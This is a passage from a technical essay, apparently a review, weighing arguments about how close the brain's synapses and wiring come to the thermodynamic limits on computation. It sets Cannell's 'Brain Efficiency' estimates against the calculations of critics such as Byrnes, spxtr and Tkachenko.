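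Carlsmith warned that these are not strict limits on the computing power needed to match the brain, which may do nothing resembling a FLOP. He compared the problem to rebuilding a bridge. If each brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge used 100,000 pounds, then 100,000 bricks will be enough to build another, provided the old one was brick. If it was steel, the amount of mortar is little help in working out how many bricks are needed. A reversible computer could also, in principle, do the work while erasing almost no information.

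To get from erasures to FLOP/s, Carlsmith also had to claim that one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does per erasure. Some of his arguments concerned algorithms. For example, deciding which way to dodge a flying rock reduces trillions of photons to one choice, which discards a lot of information. He found the hardware arguments stronger. A spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT, so the brain's hardware seems unlikely to perform many operations per 0.69 kT. But he noted that this argument would work just as well with another small number in place of 0.69, so it depends little on the Landauer bound.

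Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 from a literature that runs from 10^15 to 10^17, and notes that the question has "no canonical answer". If the brain performed 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second and erased 8 bits in each, its power use would be about 840,000 to 8,400 times the Landauer bound.

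### What the experts told Carlsmith

Carlsmith discussed the argument with several physicists and engineers, and Open Philanthropy published notes of the conversations. In *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, called the ceiling a reasonable loose bound and said that the true amount of computation is almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower. He compared the ceiling to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

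Kaplan thought most of the brain's computation is visible as information passing between synapses, and that operating near the bound would require a great deal of hidden computation inside neurons. He found this implausible because neurons are similar across species, including simple animals with very few of them. This is a good objection to Ma and Guo's figure, which requires at least 800,000 erasures per synaptic event.

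*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) reports that another physicist was very convinced that the brain cannot erase more than about 10^22 bits a second. Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain gets anywhere near this limit, partly because most of what happens in it, such as maintaining cells, has nothing to do with computing. The nerves that tell a leg to kick also use far more energy than the few bits in the message require.

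Wolpert accepted the sum as a back-of-the-envelope bound but said a rigorous version would need a large research project. The bound applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a computation, whereas the brain keeps taking in new information while its total entropy barely changes. Some of its bits are also correlated over long distances, which complicates the count because erasing two bits that always agree needs to release only as much heat as erasing one. He noted that ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins, work within about two orders of magnitude of the bound. He expected neurons to be much less efficient but said he didn't know.

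Frank was the most cautious. In *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), he described spikes and transmitter release as highly dissipative, but could not rule out that some slow chemical reactions near equilibrium help the brain compute while releasing less than kT per operation. A count of erasures would miss these reactions. He thought it reasonable to assume that their effect would be small.

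The experts disagreed about whether a limit on erasures limits computation at all. Wolpert argued that a reversible computer must eventually erase its stored records before it can be used again, which cancels the energy savings. Riedel replied that only the inputs and outputs need erasing, and that for most interesting computations these are much smaller than the intermediate results. Riedel's argument seems better, because a reversible machine can clear its intermediate results by running its steps backwards. The disagreement makes little difference for the brain, however, since none of the four experts saw evidence that neurons do this.

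The people Carlsmith consulted agreed that the brain is far from the bound. Their agreement is some evidence, but they based it mostly on general features such as the brain's warmth, noise and reliance on diffusion, and none of them offered a count of its operations. Carlsmith also warned that they were not a representative sample.

### What has to be fixed first

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) examine when a ratio of bits to joules is meaningful. They want anyone who reports one to specify which energy they counted, whether any of it is stored or passed on as useful work, how the memory resets, how finely the measurement resolves continuous quantities, how long the process takes and how they estimated the bits.

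They prove that without such rules the ratio can be as large as you like. For example, a reversible circuit can copy n bits of information about the world into a memory that someone else has already set to all 0s. If the circuit runs slowly enough, the heat it releases can be as small as you like. But this calculation leaves out the energy used to blank the memory. If the machine has to reuse its memory, it must do the blanking itself, and the Landauer bound applies again.

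For the brain, the rules about energy, resolution and resets matter most. The energy rule covers whether to use the brain's 20 watts or Levy and Calvert's 0.2 watts. Resolution matters because the information in a continuous quantity grows without limit as the measurement gets finer. Ma and Guo's use of the Planck time is an extreme case. Resets are harder to deal with because a neuron's voltage returns to its resting level after each spike, but nobody knows how much of the information in that voltage the brain was using.

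The choice of which bits to count can matter even more. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models of different sizes, trained on the same text. The larger one took about 4.4 billion more joules to train and could compress a test set of a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by a further 450 million bits. That is about 0.1 bits per joule, roughly 10^21 times fewer than the Landauer bound allows. By contrast, according to Carlsmith's report, today's digital computers use only 10^5 to 10^6 times the bound's minimum energy for each bit they erase.

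## How much work does a single synapse do each time it is used?

Counting the brain's erasures first requires deciding what a synapse does with the spikes that reach it. Cannell treats the synapse as performing an arithmetic operation and, instead of counting erasures, calculates the least energy an ordinary device would need to perform it. That minimum is high enough that a real synapse no longer looks wasteful.

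### Cannell's calculation

The basic step in an artificial neural network is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies an input by a stored number called a weight and adds the result to a running sum. *Brain Efficiency* treats a synaptic event as one such step, or a handful at most. The spike supplies the input, the synapse's strength is the weight, and the receiving cell's voltage holds the sum. Cannell counts about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each used about once every two seconds. That gives 10^14 steps a second, or closer to 10^15 if each event counts as several.

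A spike is all or nothing, so a synapse handling a single spike only multiplies by one, which is hardly arithmetic. Cannell replies that neurons also send numbers through the timing of spikes. At some synapses, two spikes in quick succession produce three times the response of one, and three produce nine times, so a short burst can represent a larger number.

The energy comes from precision. An analog device represents a number by how many charge carriers arrive (ions in a neuron, electrons in a chip), and thermal noise sends some of them the wrong way. Cannell takes the most information that N carriers could convey and subtracts what the noise destroys:

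precision in bits = log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe × N × α(1 − α))

Cannell sets α, the chance that any one carrier goes astray, at 0.06, which is about what thermal noise produces at 70 millivolts, a typical voltage for neurons. At that value 2πe × α(1 − α) is about 1, and the formula simplifies to ½ log₂ N, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many carriers. Eight bits take 4^8, or 65,536, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000.

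At 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, a synaptic event needs 10,000 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10^-15 joules. Across the whole brain, that adds up to the 0.1 to 1 watt he allots to synapses.

This minimum is about 540,000 times the Landauer bound of kT ln 2. Both sides therefore accept that a synapse uses far more energy than the bound, but they disagree about whether it has to.

Cannell's formula allows a device that uses much less energy than the one he chose. If each carrier has 0.3 electronvolts instead of 0.1, α falls to about 10^-5 and the noise almost disappears. Then 256 carriers are enough for 8 bits, and their total energy is 77 electronvolts, less than a hundredth of Cannell's figure. He dismisses perfectly reliable carriers because they would take unrealistic amounts of energy, including in the wires, but 0.3 electronvolts is well within the range of 0.1 to 1 that he allows per bit for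 each segment of wire. The lower-energy device would have to control its carriers one at a time, as a digital circuit does, and a neuron can't do that. So the figure of 100,000 carriers applies to devices that run at the brain's voltage and don't control carriers individually, which are only some of the conventional machines that engineers could build.

### How precise is a synapse?

Cannell gives three reasons for assuming 8 bits. Artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn. Measurements put synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at around 5 bits. Digital multipliers start to outperform analog ones at about 8 bits. The last reason explains why an analog synapse would not go much above 8 bits, but it is not evidence that synapses reach 8 bits.

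In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus about six micrometres across. They measured its dendritic spines, the small knobs on which many synapses sit. A larger spine generally means a stronger synapse. In a few places, one axon had made two synapses on the same dendrite, so both had received the same spikes and shared a receiving cell. If experience sets the strength of synapses precisely, the two should match. Across 17 such pairs, including some from two other rats, the spines nearly matched, with a typical variation within a pair of only 8.3% of the average volume.

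Spine volumes in the block varied by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 26 sizes fit into that range if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, which amounts to 4.7 bits.

Later estimates are similar or lower. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed the same block with a different method and found 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits. This only weakly confirms the earlier estimate, because the tissue and several of the authors are the same. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) covers several mammals and gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits, with about 2.7 for spine volumes in rat hippocampus. The lowest estimate comes from *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* (2024), which cites experiments in which synapses seemed to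 switch between just two strengths, which would be one bit.

None of these estimates is close to 8 bits, and Cannell's formula is very sensitive to the number of bits. The table shows the formula's results at 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, without his rounding.

| Precision | Carriers | Least energy per event | Multiple of the Landauer bound | Least power for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 4 | 0.4 eV | 22 | 6 to 60 microwatts |
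| 2.7 bits | 42 | 4 eV | 230 | 0.07 to 0.7 milliwatts |
| 4.7 bits | 680 | 68 eV | 3,600 | 1 to 11 milliwatts |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 6,600 eV | 350,000 | 0.1 to 1 watt |

At the precision that Bartol and colleagues measured, the brain's synapses would need about a hundredth of the power that Cannell attributes to them. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses work well below 8 bits, but argues that the few precise ones dominate average energy use because energy rises so steeply with precision. He is right about the arithmetic, since the average would still be about a tenth of his figure if one synapse in ten worked at 8 bits. But he describes large synapses as precise and small ones as crude, while Bartol and colleagues found that small spines matched their partners as closely as large ones did.

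### One spike at a time

Those figures describe how much a synapse stores. A multiplier must also read the weight each time it is used, and real synapses do this badly. Many spikes release no packet of transmitter, and Bartol and colleagues worked out how many spikes it would take to average away this randomness and match the precision of the spines. If each spike causes a release with probability p, the number needed is

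n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

Reading out the stored strength would take 145 spikes when p is 0.5 and 1,306 when p is 0.1. At one spike a second, the less reliable synapse would need almost 22 minutes. The paper concludes that the stored strength cannot be read out from a single spike, and lists other sources of noise that would make the readout take longer.

The response to a release is noisy too. Stone (2026), in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, notes that the effect of a single packet can vary by as much as half its average size in the central nervous system. From his model, he estimates that a spike conveys up to 3.58 bits at the synapses that relay signals from the eye to the cortex, close to an earlier measurement of 3.6. This estimate, the highest here for a single spike, requires a signal-to-noise ratio of about 142 in his equations. A synapse with a release probability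 of one half could reach that ratio only with about 142 independent release sites. Synapses in the block of hippocampus had an average of about 15 packets docked and ready.

A typical synaptic event is much less precise than an 8-bit multiplication, and is probably equivalent to an operation of one or two bits. A neuron can tolerate this because it adds up thousands of inputs and many of the errors cancel. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (2021) found in simulations that imprecise synapses can save energy in networks that learn how reliable each synapse should be.

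### What the ions are for

Yudkowsky understated the number of ions when he complained about some 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions for every spike. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, lists figures from Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget. A packet holds about 4,000 molecules of glutamate, according to *Number of ATP molecules that are used to recycle each glutamate*, so Yudkowsky's 10,000 would be two or three packets. Pumping the ions back afterwards takes about 137,000 ATP per packet, according to *Number of ATP to be hydrolyzed for reversing the ion movements*, which is about 400,000 ions at three sodium ions per ATP. Some of that pumping is needed only because the channels let potassium out while sodium comes in, so 1.42 sodium ions enter for every unit of charge that changes the voltage, according to *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by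 Visual Pathway Synapses* (2015).

Cannell sees the number of ions as support. He says his formula required about 10^5 carriers before he compared that figure with the 400,000 ions that cross the receiving membrane, and the two agree to within a factor of about four. If those ions were independent carriers, his formula would give over 9 bits for the synapse.

But the ions aren't independent, because they pass through a limited number of channels, and whether each channel opens is a matter of chance. Bartol and colleagues note that a spine has between 2 and 20 NMDA receptors, one of the main kinds of channel, and that only a few of them conduct at any moment. The noise therefore depends mostly on how many packets and channels take part, and sending more ions through the same few channels would do little to reduce it. The match with 10^5 looks like a coincidence, or is at least poor evidence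 that the ions are there to provide precision.

*The sum of energy expended per vesicle of glutamate released* gives a total of 164,000 ATP per release, including the other steps. That is about 1.4 × 10^-14 joules, nine times Cannell's minimum. If only one spike in five triggers a release, the average per spike is about 2.8 × 10^-15 joules, less than twice his minimum. This low average doesn't support his argument, because it depends on four spikes in five releasing nothing, and a synapse that fails that often can't be multiplying to 8 bits.

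Cannell based his answer to Yudkowsky on the argument that a synapse stores and updates its weight as well as multiplying by it. He said artificial networks can run on weights of 4 bits or fewer, but learning needs about 8 bits because the stored weight has to accumulate many small, noisy corrections.

This is a good reason for a synapse to store its weight precisely, but it does not show that each event needs so many ions. The weight is stored in the size of the spine and its stock of receptors, which remain in place as ions flow in and out. According to Bartol and colleagues, one of the enzymes that help produce lasting synaptic changes adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours. By Cannell's own formula, a 4-bit reading needs only 256 carriers.

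Some of the ions are needed to amplify the synapse's signal and push it along the dendrite, as Cannell pointed out. Changing the voltage of a long piece of membrane takes a lot of charge, however imprecise the signal is. That energy is used to send signals, so it can't also be counted as energy used for arithmetic.

### The digital route

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil also objected to the calculation, pointing out that physics does not require multiplication to be analog. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so even if a machine erased both after multiplying them, the minimum heat it would have to release is less than 0.32 electronvolts (16 × 0.02). Cannell's analog multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts, roughly 20,000 times as much.

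They also considered whether the brain might need its noise, in which case an exact digital multiplier would be a poor substitute. Adding noise would not raise the minimum energy, because a device can draw random bits from the heat around it. Drawing random bits is the reverse of erasing them, and in principle it returns energy to the device.

Cannell called the figure of 0.32 electronvolts nonsense, partly because it doesn't reflect how engineers build multipliers. An ordinary circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers by forming 64 one-bit products and adding them in stages, and a conventional chip discards each intermediate result. Cannell estimated elsewhere that a circuit doing everything he credits to a synapse would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. If each transistor uses an electronvolt per operation, and the wires use about ten times as much, the total is at least 10^5 electronvolts,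 compared with about 90,000 for a real synaptic release.

His numbers are reasonably consistent for ordinary chips. If each of the 512 or so bits that a present-day multiplier erases takes one electronvolt, and the wires take ten times that, an 8-bit multiplication uses about 5,000 electronvolts. That is close to the analog figure, which agrees with his remark that the two kinds of device break even at around 8 bits.

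Cannell's estimate is fair for conventional chips, but it is not a thermodynamic limit, and it depends on 8 bits being the right precision. A digital circuit would need far fewer parts to multiply at 2 or 3 bits.

### Does a synapse compute what it takes to simulate one?

Another commenter granted that a precise analog multiplication takes far more energy than erasing one bit, but objected that Cannell had confused the work of simulating a synapse with the work a synapse does. They argued that even if predicting the movements of gas particles in a box took 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and someone proved that no faster method exists, the particles would not be performing 10^15 operations a second.

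The commenter argued that a chip's speed rating, by contrast, describes what the whole machine can do for its user. A chip rated at a million operations a second can correctly multiply any million pairs of numbers in a second. Nobody can give a brain 10^15 pairs of numbers and get back their products. A synapse resembles a multiplier only over a limited range of inputs, and an engineer allowed to build an analog circuit to such loose standards could use cheaper parts that need less energy.

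Cannell replied that calling any physical system a computer means matching its physical states to steps of a calculation, so the objection would apply equally to a graphics chip. Chips need exact specifications because factories make millions of identical copies, whereas a brain can learn to exploit the quirks of its own parts. He also separated hardware from software, arguing that the brain has a certain capacity however well it uses it, just as a chip can perform a certain number of operations a second even if its program wastes most of them.

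That is a sensible way to compare machines, but it leaves a gap in the argument. Joseph Carlsmith wanted to know how much computing would be enough to match the brain, and the amount needed to simulate a synapse is a reasonable guide to that. Cannell claims that no conventional machine could think on much less energy, so he has to show that thinking requires something like 10^14 multiplications a second. The commenter was right that this has not been shown. Engineers can often remove many of the connections in a trained artificial network without changing its behaviour much, and the commenter expected the same to be true of the brain.

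Cannell's best reply was that artificial neural networks, which he regards as reverse-engineered brains, have succeeded as he predicted. Their success suggests that large numbers of multiplications are a good way to produce intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that they are the most efficient way.

### Multiplying without a minimum cost

Cannell's analog figure, like his figure of one electronvolt per erased bit, assumes that the device loses the energy of every carrier each time it is used. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, works out what physics requires of an analog network without making that assumption.

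He treats the network as a system of springs. The value of each neuron is a position, and a spring pulls it towards the value that the previous layer calls for. The energy stored in the springs is

H = (κ/2) Σ ‖xₙ − fₙ(Wₙxₙ₋₁ + bₙ)‖²

where xₙ holds the values in layer n, Wₙ and bₙ are the weights and offsets, fₙ is the function that the neurons apply to their summed inputs, and κ is the stiffness of the springs. For any input, there is exactly one arrangement in which every spring is slack, and it gives the correct output.

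If the input changes slowly, the positions slide from one slack arrangement to the next. Tkachenko proves that the free energy (the energy available to do work) is the same for every input and every set of weights, so a slow change takes no net work. The multiplications happen through the springs that couple the neurons, and none of them requires a minimum amount of energy. Landauer's bound covers memories with several long-lived states, so it doesn't apply to this machine, which has only one resting state for each input and nothing to erase.

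A useful machine also has to finish its calculation, and moving the positions faster creates more drag. For a network that has just enough time to settle, Tkachenko's minimum energy is about Γ × kT for each neuron in the widest layer, where Γ is roughly the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. Eight bits of precision would make Γ about 65,536, the same as Cannell's unrounded number of carriers. So Cannell is right that the energy needed rises very quickly with precision when a machine must work at a fixed speed. But Tkachenko's machine uses this energy once per neuron, rather than once per synapse as Cannell's does. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, that makes Tkachenko's minimum tens of thousands of times lower. Taking twice as long also halves it.

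Tkachenko's main figure is lower still, about kT per neuron of the widest layer. It applies when the precision comes from stronger coupling between layers, which also makes the network settle more slowly, so the two effects cancel. For a language model with 65 billion parameters, he estimates a minimum of about 10^-14 joules per token at the fastest useful speed. Present hardware uses about 1 joule per token, and an irreversible digital machine at the Landauer bound would use about 10^-8 joules.

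He tested the theory on a simulated network with 64 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 10 outputs that recognised handwritten digits. When the inputs changed slowly, the work came within 4% of his limit. When they changed too fast for the network to settle, its accuracy fell to chance.

Learning, by contrast, takes at least a few kT per parameter to set the weights, however slowly it is done. This energy is needed only once for the whole of training, and it is tiny compared with the energy needed to move 10^5 carriers each time a synapse is used. It does not include the energy needed to hold the weights in place afterwards.

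Tkachenko says his figures describe an ideal material. Real machines would also need energy for control, measurement, data conversion, error correction and building the many couplings, and these uses dominate today. His proof also does not cover attention, the operation that lets language models relate distant words.

A synapse couldn't work like this, because its ions lose their energy as heat when they flow through open channels, and the pumps have to replace it. Cannell's minimum may be fair for devices that signal with ions in this way, but Tkachenko's result shows that multiplication itself does not require that much energy.

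## How much energy must a wire lose to carry a signal?

Cannell's estimate for the brain's wiring, about 1 watt, does not depend on what synapses compute. Axons and dendrites fill much of the brain, as metal wires do in a chip. He argues that an ordinary wire must lose a certain amount of energy for each bit it carries each nanometre, so a machine with the brain's layout could not carry the brain's signals on much less power. His figure for this loss is close to what real chips use, which convinced him that his reasoning was right. His critics accept the figure for today's chips but reject the reasoning.

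### A wire as a row of tiles

*Brain Efficiency* treats a wire as a row of tiles, each of which receives a bit from the tile before it and passes it on. Each tile loses one bit energy, which Cannell puts between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt. For the length of a tile he uses the electron's de Broglie wavelength, the wavelength that quantum mechanics assigns to a moving particle. This is 1.2 nanometres for an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy and a few nanometres at 0.1, and he rounds it to one. The energy per bit is then

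1 eV per nm = 1.6 × 10^-19 joules per nm

which he rounds down to 100 femtojoules per millimetre. With 0.1 electronvolts per tile it is about 10, though he thinks that would require elaborate error correction.

Real chip wires use tens of femtojoules per bit per millimetre. One paper Cannell cites reports 40.4 for a link designed to save energy. He says the model predicted this and other measurements before he looked them up.

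Cannell gets 1 watt for the brain by assuming that its wires carry 10 bits a second on average. His inputs imply a total wire length of about a billion metres, which is plausible, since Lennie's 100 millimetres of axon per neuron comes to two billion metres for the 20 billion neurons of the human neocortex. But 10 bits a second looks too high. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes a second, each spike would have to carry about 60 bits. With three bits per spike and Cannell's rate of one spike every two seconds, the wires would carry 1.5 bits a second, and the tile model would give 0.15 watts instead of 1.

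Cannell uses the same model to explain why graphics chips are badly suited to running brain-sized networks. If a chip has to fetch 10^15 bits of connection weights from memory three centimetres away at every step, then at 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre each step takes 3 kilojoules, and 100 steps a second take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores its weights at the synapses and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, so it moves about 10,000 times fewer numbers that far. This point doesn't depend on the tile model, because it relies only on the energy that chip wires use in practice.

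Cannell defended the tiles against critics by imagining a wire cut in half. He argued that sending a bit reliably from one end of a wire to the other takes about one electronvolt. Each half is also a wire, and the first must pass the bit to the second, so the two halves together take two electronvolts. Cutting each half again brings the total to four, and the division continues until the pieces are one tile long.

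### What happens in a real wire

Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, points out that all the digital information on Earth travels around the Sun every year using almost no energy. The Landauer bound applies to erasure, so Cannell's argument works only if each tile erases information as the bit passes.

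A wire can carry a signal without erasing a bit in each stretch, as Byrnes shows with the example of a wire 100 micrometres long. A transistor at one end raises the voltage over about 0.1 nanoseconds. A signal crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises everywhere together. Copying one bit over another must release heat because two separate one-bit memories have four possible states (00, 01, 10 and 11), and copying leaves only two. Neighbouring stretches of the wire are never at different voltages, so they aren't separate bits and no states are lost.

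Cannell replied that this would be true only of a wire perfectly insulated from its surroundings. He said a real wire picks up thermal noise at every nanometre, and the bit quickly decays unless each step uses energy to restore it. Byrnes answered that engineers have well-tested formulas for the noise in wires, and none of them includes such an effect. Once you know a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length, nothing else about its electrons matters. For example, electrons can travel much further between collisions in one metal wire than in another with the same resistance, and you could not tell the two wires apart with any ordinary electrical measurement.

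Noise sets a minimum energy for the wire as a whole, not for each part of it. A wire stores charge like a capacitor, and a millimetre of chip wire has a capacitance of about 9 × 10^-14 farads. If Cannell is right that a reliable bit needs one electronvolt, the wire holds that much energy at only 1.9 millivolts, about nine times the random voltage that heat produces in it. Each half of the wire then holds only half an electronvolt, but heat cannot flip one half alone because the metal joins them. The bit therefore needs one electronvolt for the whole millimetre, a million times less than the tile model's figure.

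The minimum is higher per unit length in shorter wires. One electronvolt corresponds to about 6 millivolts in a wire 100 micrometres long, 190 millivolts in one 100 nanometres long, and almost 2 volts in one a nanometre long. At one nanometre, the energy per nanometre matches Cannell's, so the tile model is roughly right for a wire only one tile long.

### Why chips use so much more

Chips use far more than this minimum because of how they charge their wires. A power supply that charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V delivers an energy of CV². The wire stores half, and the other half becomes heat on the way in:

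heat = ∫ (V²/R) e^(−2t/RC) dt = ½CV²

The resistance R determines how long the charging takes, but not how much heat it releases. When the wire discharges, the stored half of the energy also becomes heat. Raising the supply voltage gradually would waste less energy, just as erasing a bit slowly does, but Byrnes thinks this is unrealistic in chips.

The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so the voltage matters most. Chips use about 500 millivolts because their transistors block current with an energy barrier, and electrons with enough thermal energy leak over it. At room temperature, each 60 millivolts or so reduces the leak at most tenfold, so a switch that turns off properly needs several hundred millivolts.

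A chip wire could carry a signal with much less energy than it uses today. Byrnes estimates that 0.7 millivolts is twenty times the noise in a wire running at 3 gigahertz. Chip makers use 500 millivolts for both wires and transistors, so the wires lose about half a million times more energy than they would at 0.7 millivolts. Byrnes credits the idea of low-voltage wires to Eli Yablonovitch, an engineer at Berkeley who has long argued that wires and transistors need very different voltages. Byrnes says that lowering the wire voltage would take a new kind of switch or a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, and he doesn't expect either soon.

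He also allows that reliable communication might require up to 20 kT per bit, whatever the distance. For a millimetre-long wire, that would still be about a million times less than 100 femtojoules.

### Why the tile model gives the right figure

Byrnes's account also predicts what chips use. He takes the capacitance per metre to be ten times the electric constant ε₀, which is 8.85 × 10^-12 farads per metre. He then halves the energy, because a bit is the same as the one before it half the time and the wire doesn't need to change. At 500 millivolts,

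½ × 10ε₀ × V² = ½ × 8.85 × 10^-11 × 0.25 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-11 joules per metre

or 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Strictly, he should halve it again, because each change of voltage loses ½CV² and not CV². On the other hand, a commenter found measurements of Intel's wires that put the capacitance at around 15 times ε₀ or a little more. These corrections roughly cancel, and neither would matter in an estimate this rough.

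Both accounts give a figure within the range of real chips, and Cannell thought this was very unlikely to be chance. He pointed out that one electron per volt in each 1.23-nanometre tile is a capacitance of 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre, almost exactly what a simple model of a coaxial wire gives.

The match is easier to understand if charge is counted in electrons. Raising a wire's voltage by one volt adds about half an electron's charge per nanometre with Byrnes's capacitance, and about one electron's charge with Intel's. Cannell's model assigns one electron and one volt to each nanometre, so near one volt it has to agree with the capacitance calculation. The coincidence is not very surprising, because two electrons a nanometre apart repel each other with an energy of about 1.4 electronvolts, and formulas that combine electrons, volts and nanometres tend to give numbers close to one.

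The two models scale differently with voltage. At 1 volt, Cannell's tile model gives about 100 femtojoules per millimetre and Byrnes's capacitor model gives 44. At 100 millivolts, they give 10 and 0.44. Below that, Cannell holds that the wire must use more electrons to keep the bit energy up, so his figure stops falling, while Byrnes's keeps falling with the square of the voltage. The tile model works only because transistors happen to need roughly half a volt.

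### A hundred metres of coaxial cable

The other way to test the tile model is to find a wire that loses less energy than the model's minimum. Erdil suggested calculating the heat lost in a real cable, and spxtr, a nanoelectronics physicist, did so for a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long. The manufacturer gives its loss as 10.9 decibels at 5 gigahertz. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reprints the calculation, which contains a small error.

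1. Send a signal of 1 watt into the cable. A loss of 10.9 decibels leaves 10^-1.09 of it, so 81 milliwatts come out (spxtr wrote 94) and 919 milliwatts become heat.
2. Estimate the noise. At 370 kelvin, thermal noise over a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz is about 2.5 × 10^-11 watts.
3. Find the most information that the cable can carry. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives this as B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the received signal and N the noise. The answer is about 160 billion bits a second.
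4. Divide the heat by the number of bits and by 100 metres. The result is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, against spxtr's 0.05.

That is about 170 times less than the lower end of Cannell's range. Raising the noise a hundredfold adds only about a quarter to the energy, and raising the loss to 50 decibels nearly doubles it. The signal power matters much more, but it would take over 200 watts to raise the energy to 10 femtojoules. Erdil noted that the energy per bit keeps falling as the power does. In the limit of a very weak and slow signal, the corrected figure is 4 × 10^-10 femtojoules per millimetre.

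The example still holds if no real receiver could reach the theoretical capacity, which requires distinguishing more than 50,000 signal levels. Suppose the cable carries 1 milliwatt and uses only two signal levels, at five billion bits a second. About 80 microwatts reach the far end, more than a million times the noise, and the loss is about 0.002 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

Cannell objected that attenuation describes a steady current, while a signal has to accelerate the electrons from rest for each bit. His critics replied that the attenuation figure was for high-frequency signals, so it already includes any such effect. They seem right, because signal energy that enters a cable and does not come out must have been lost on the way.

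He also pointed out that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. For example, 10-gigabit Ethernet can use 5 watts over 100 metres, which is 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. But those figures include the electronics at each end. One data sheet in the discussion listed the same limit, under 1 watt, for every length of cable, so dividing the power by the length is a poor measure of the energy lost in the wire.

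Cannell had said that he would change his mind if someone showed him a conventional wire that could confidently be said to use less than 2 femtojoules. He did not count the coaxial cable as a conventional wire in the relevant sense. In his view, a wave travelling down a thick cable resembles light in an optical fibre, which he had excluded from the start, and such a cable is far too wide to connect transistors.

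This is partly fair. DaemonicSigil, who had made a similar calculation, agreed that it doesn't apply inside a chip, where the wires are much shorter than the signal's wavelength and the driver has to charge the whole wire. The cable therefore doesn't show how to build a better chip, but it does refute the general rule that a resistive wire must lose a bit energy at every nanometre, which *Brain Efficiency* relied on in its derivation.

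### What the tiles were for

Cannell took the tile model from Cavin, Zhirnov and their colleagues, and asked his critics more than once whether those engineers were wrong. The critics said the papers were fine but described something else.

*Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues, 2003) examines how small and closely packed switches can get. In the later tile papers, according to a commenter on Byrnes's post, a processor miniaturised as far as possible consists of switches and connections that are all about one tile across. Each switch has to pass its result to several others, typically four (its fan-out). An electron spread along the connection might turn up at any of the four inputs, so the switch must send enough electrons to make it likely that each input receives one. This happens to take about one switching energy per tile of connection. That is the energy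 needed to copy one result to several places, and it doesn't measure the energy needed to carry a bit a long way.

The same engineers, Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni, model a long wire as a capacitor in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations* (2014). They assume a capacitance of ε₀ per metre and a voltage of kT/e, or about 26 millivolts, which they think is the smallest a device could distinguish. This gives a minimum of ε₀(kT/e)², about 10^-14 joules per bit per metre. That is 0.01 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, a thousand times below the bottom of Cannell's range.

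The table applies the different accounts to a billion metres of wire carrying 10 bits a second, Cannell's assumptions for the brain.

| Account | Femtojoules per bit per mm | Power for the brain's wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Tile model, 1 eV per tile | 100 | 1 watt |
| Tile model, 0.1 eV per tile | 10 | 0.1 watts |
| Byrnes's capacitor at 500 millivolts | 11 | 0.1 watts |
| Zhirnov and colleagues' minimum for long wires | 0.01 | 0.1 milliwatts |
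| Capacitor holding 1 eV in each millimetre of wire | 0.00016 | 1.6 microwatts |

The first three rows describe wires like those in present chips. The last two are calculated from the limits set by noise, assuming that a receiver can read a signal of a few millivolts or tens of millivolts.

The paper from which Cannell borrowed his model also treats wires as a serious problem. Its minimum energy for a wire one centimetre long is still about 10,000 times its minimum for a logic operation, and it lists fixed wiring among the main limits on computers. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) cite a 2004 finding that wires used about half of a chip's switching power, and they think wires have probably come to dominate since. Allowing for transistors, wires and leakage, they estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient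 than those of 2023, which is somewhat more than the ten to a hundred times that Cannell thought possible.

### Brains and chips on the same frontier

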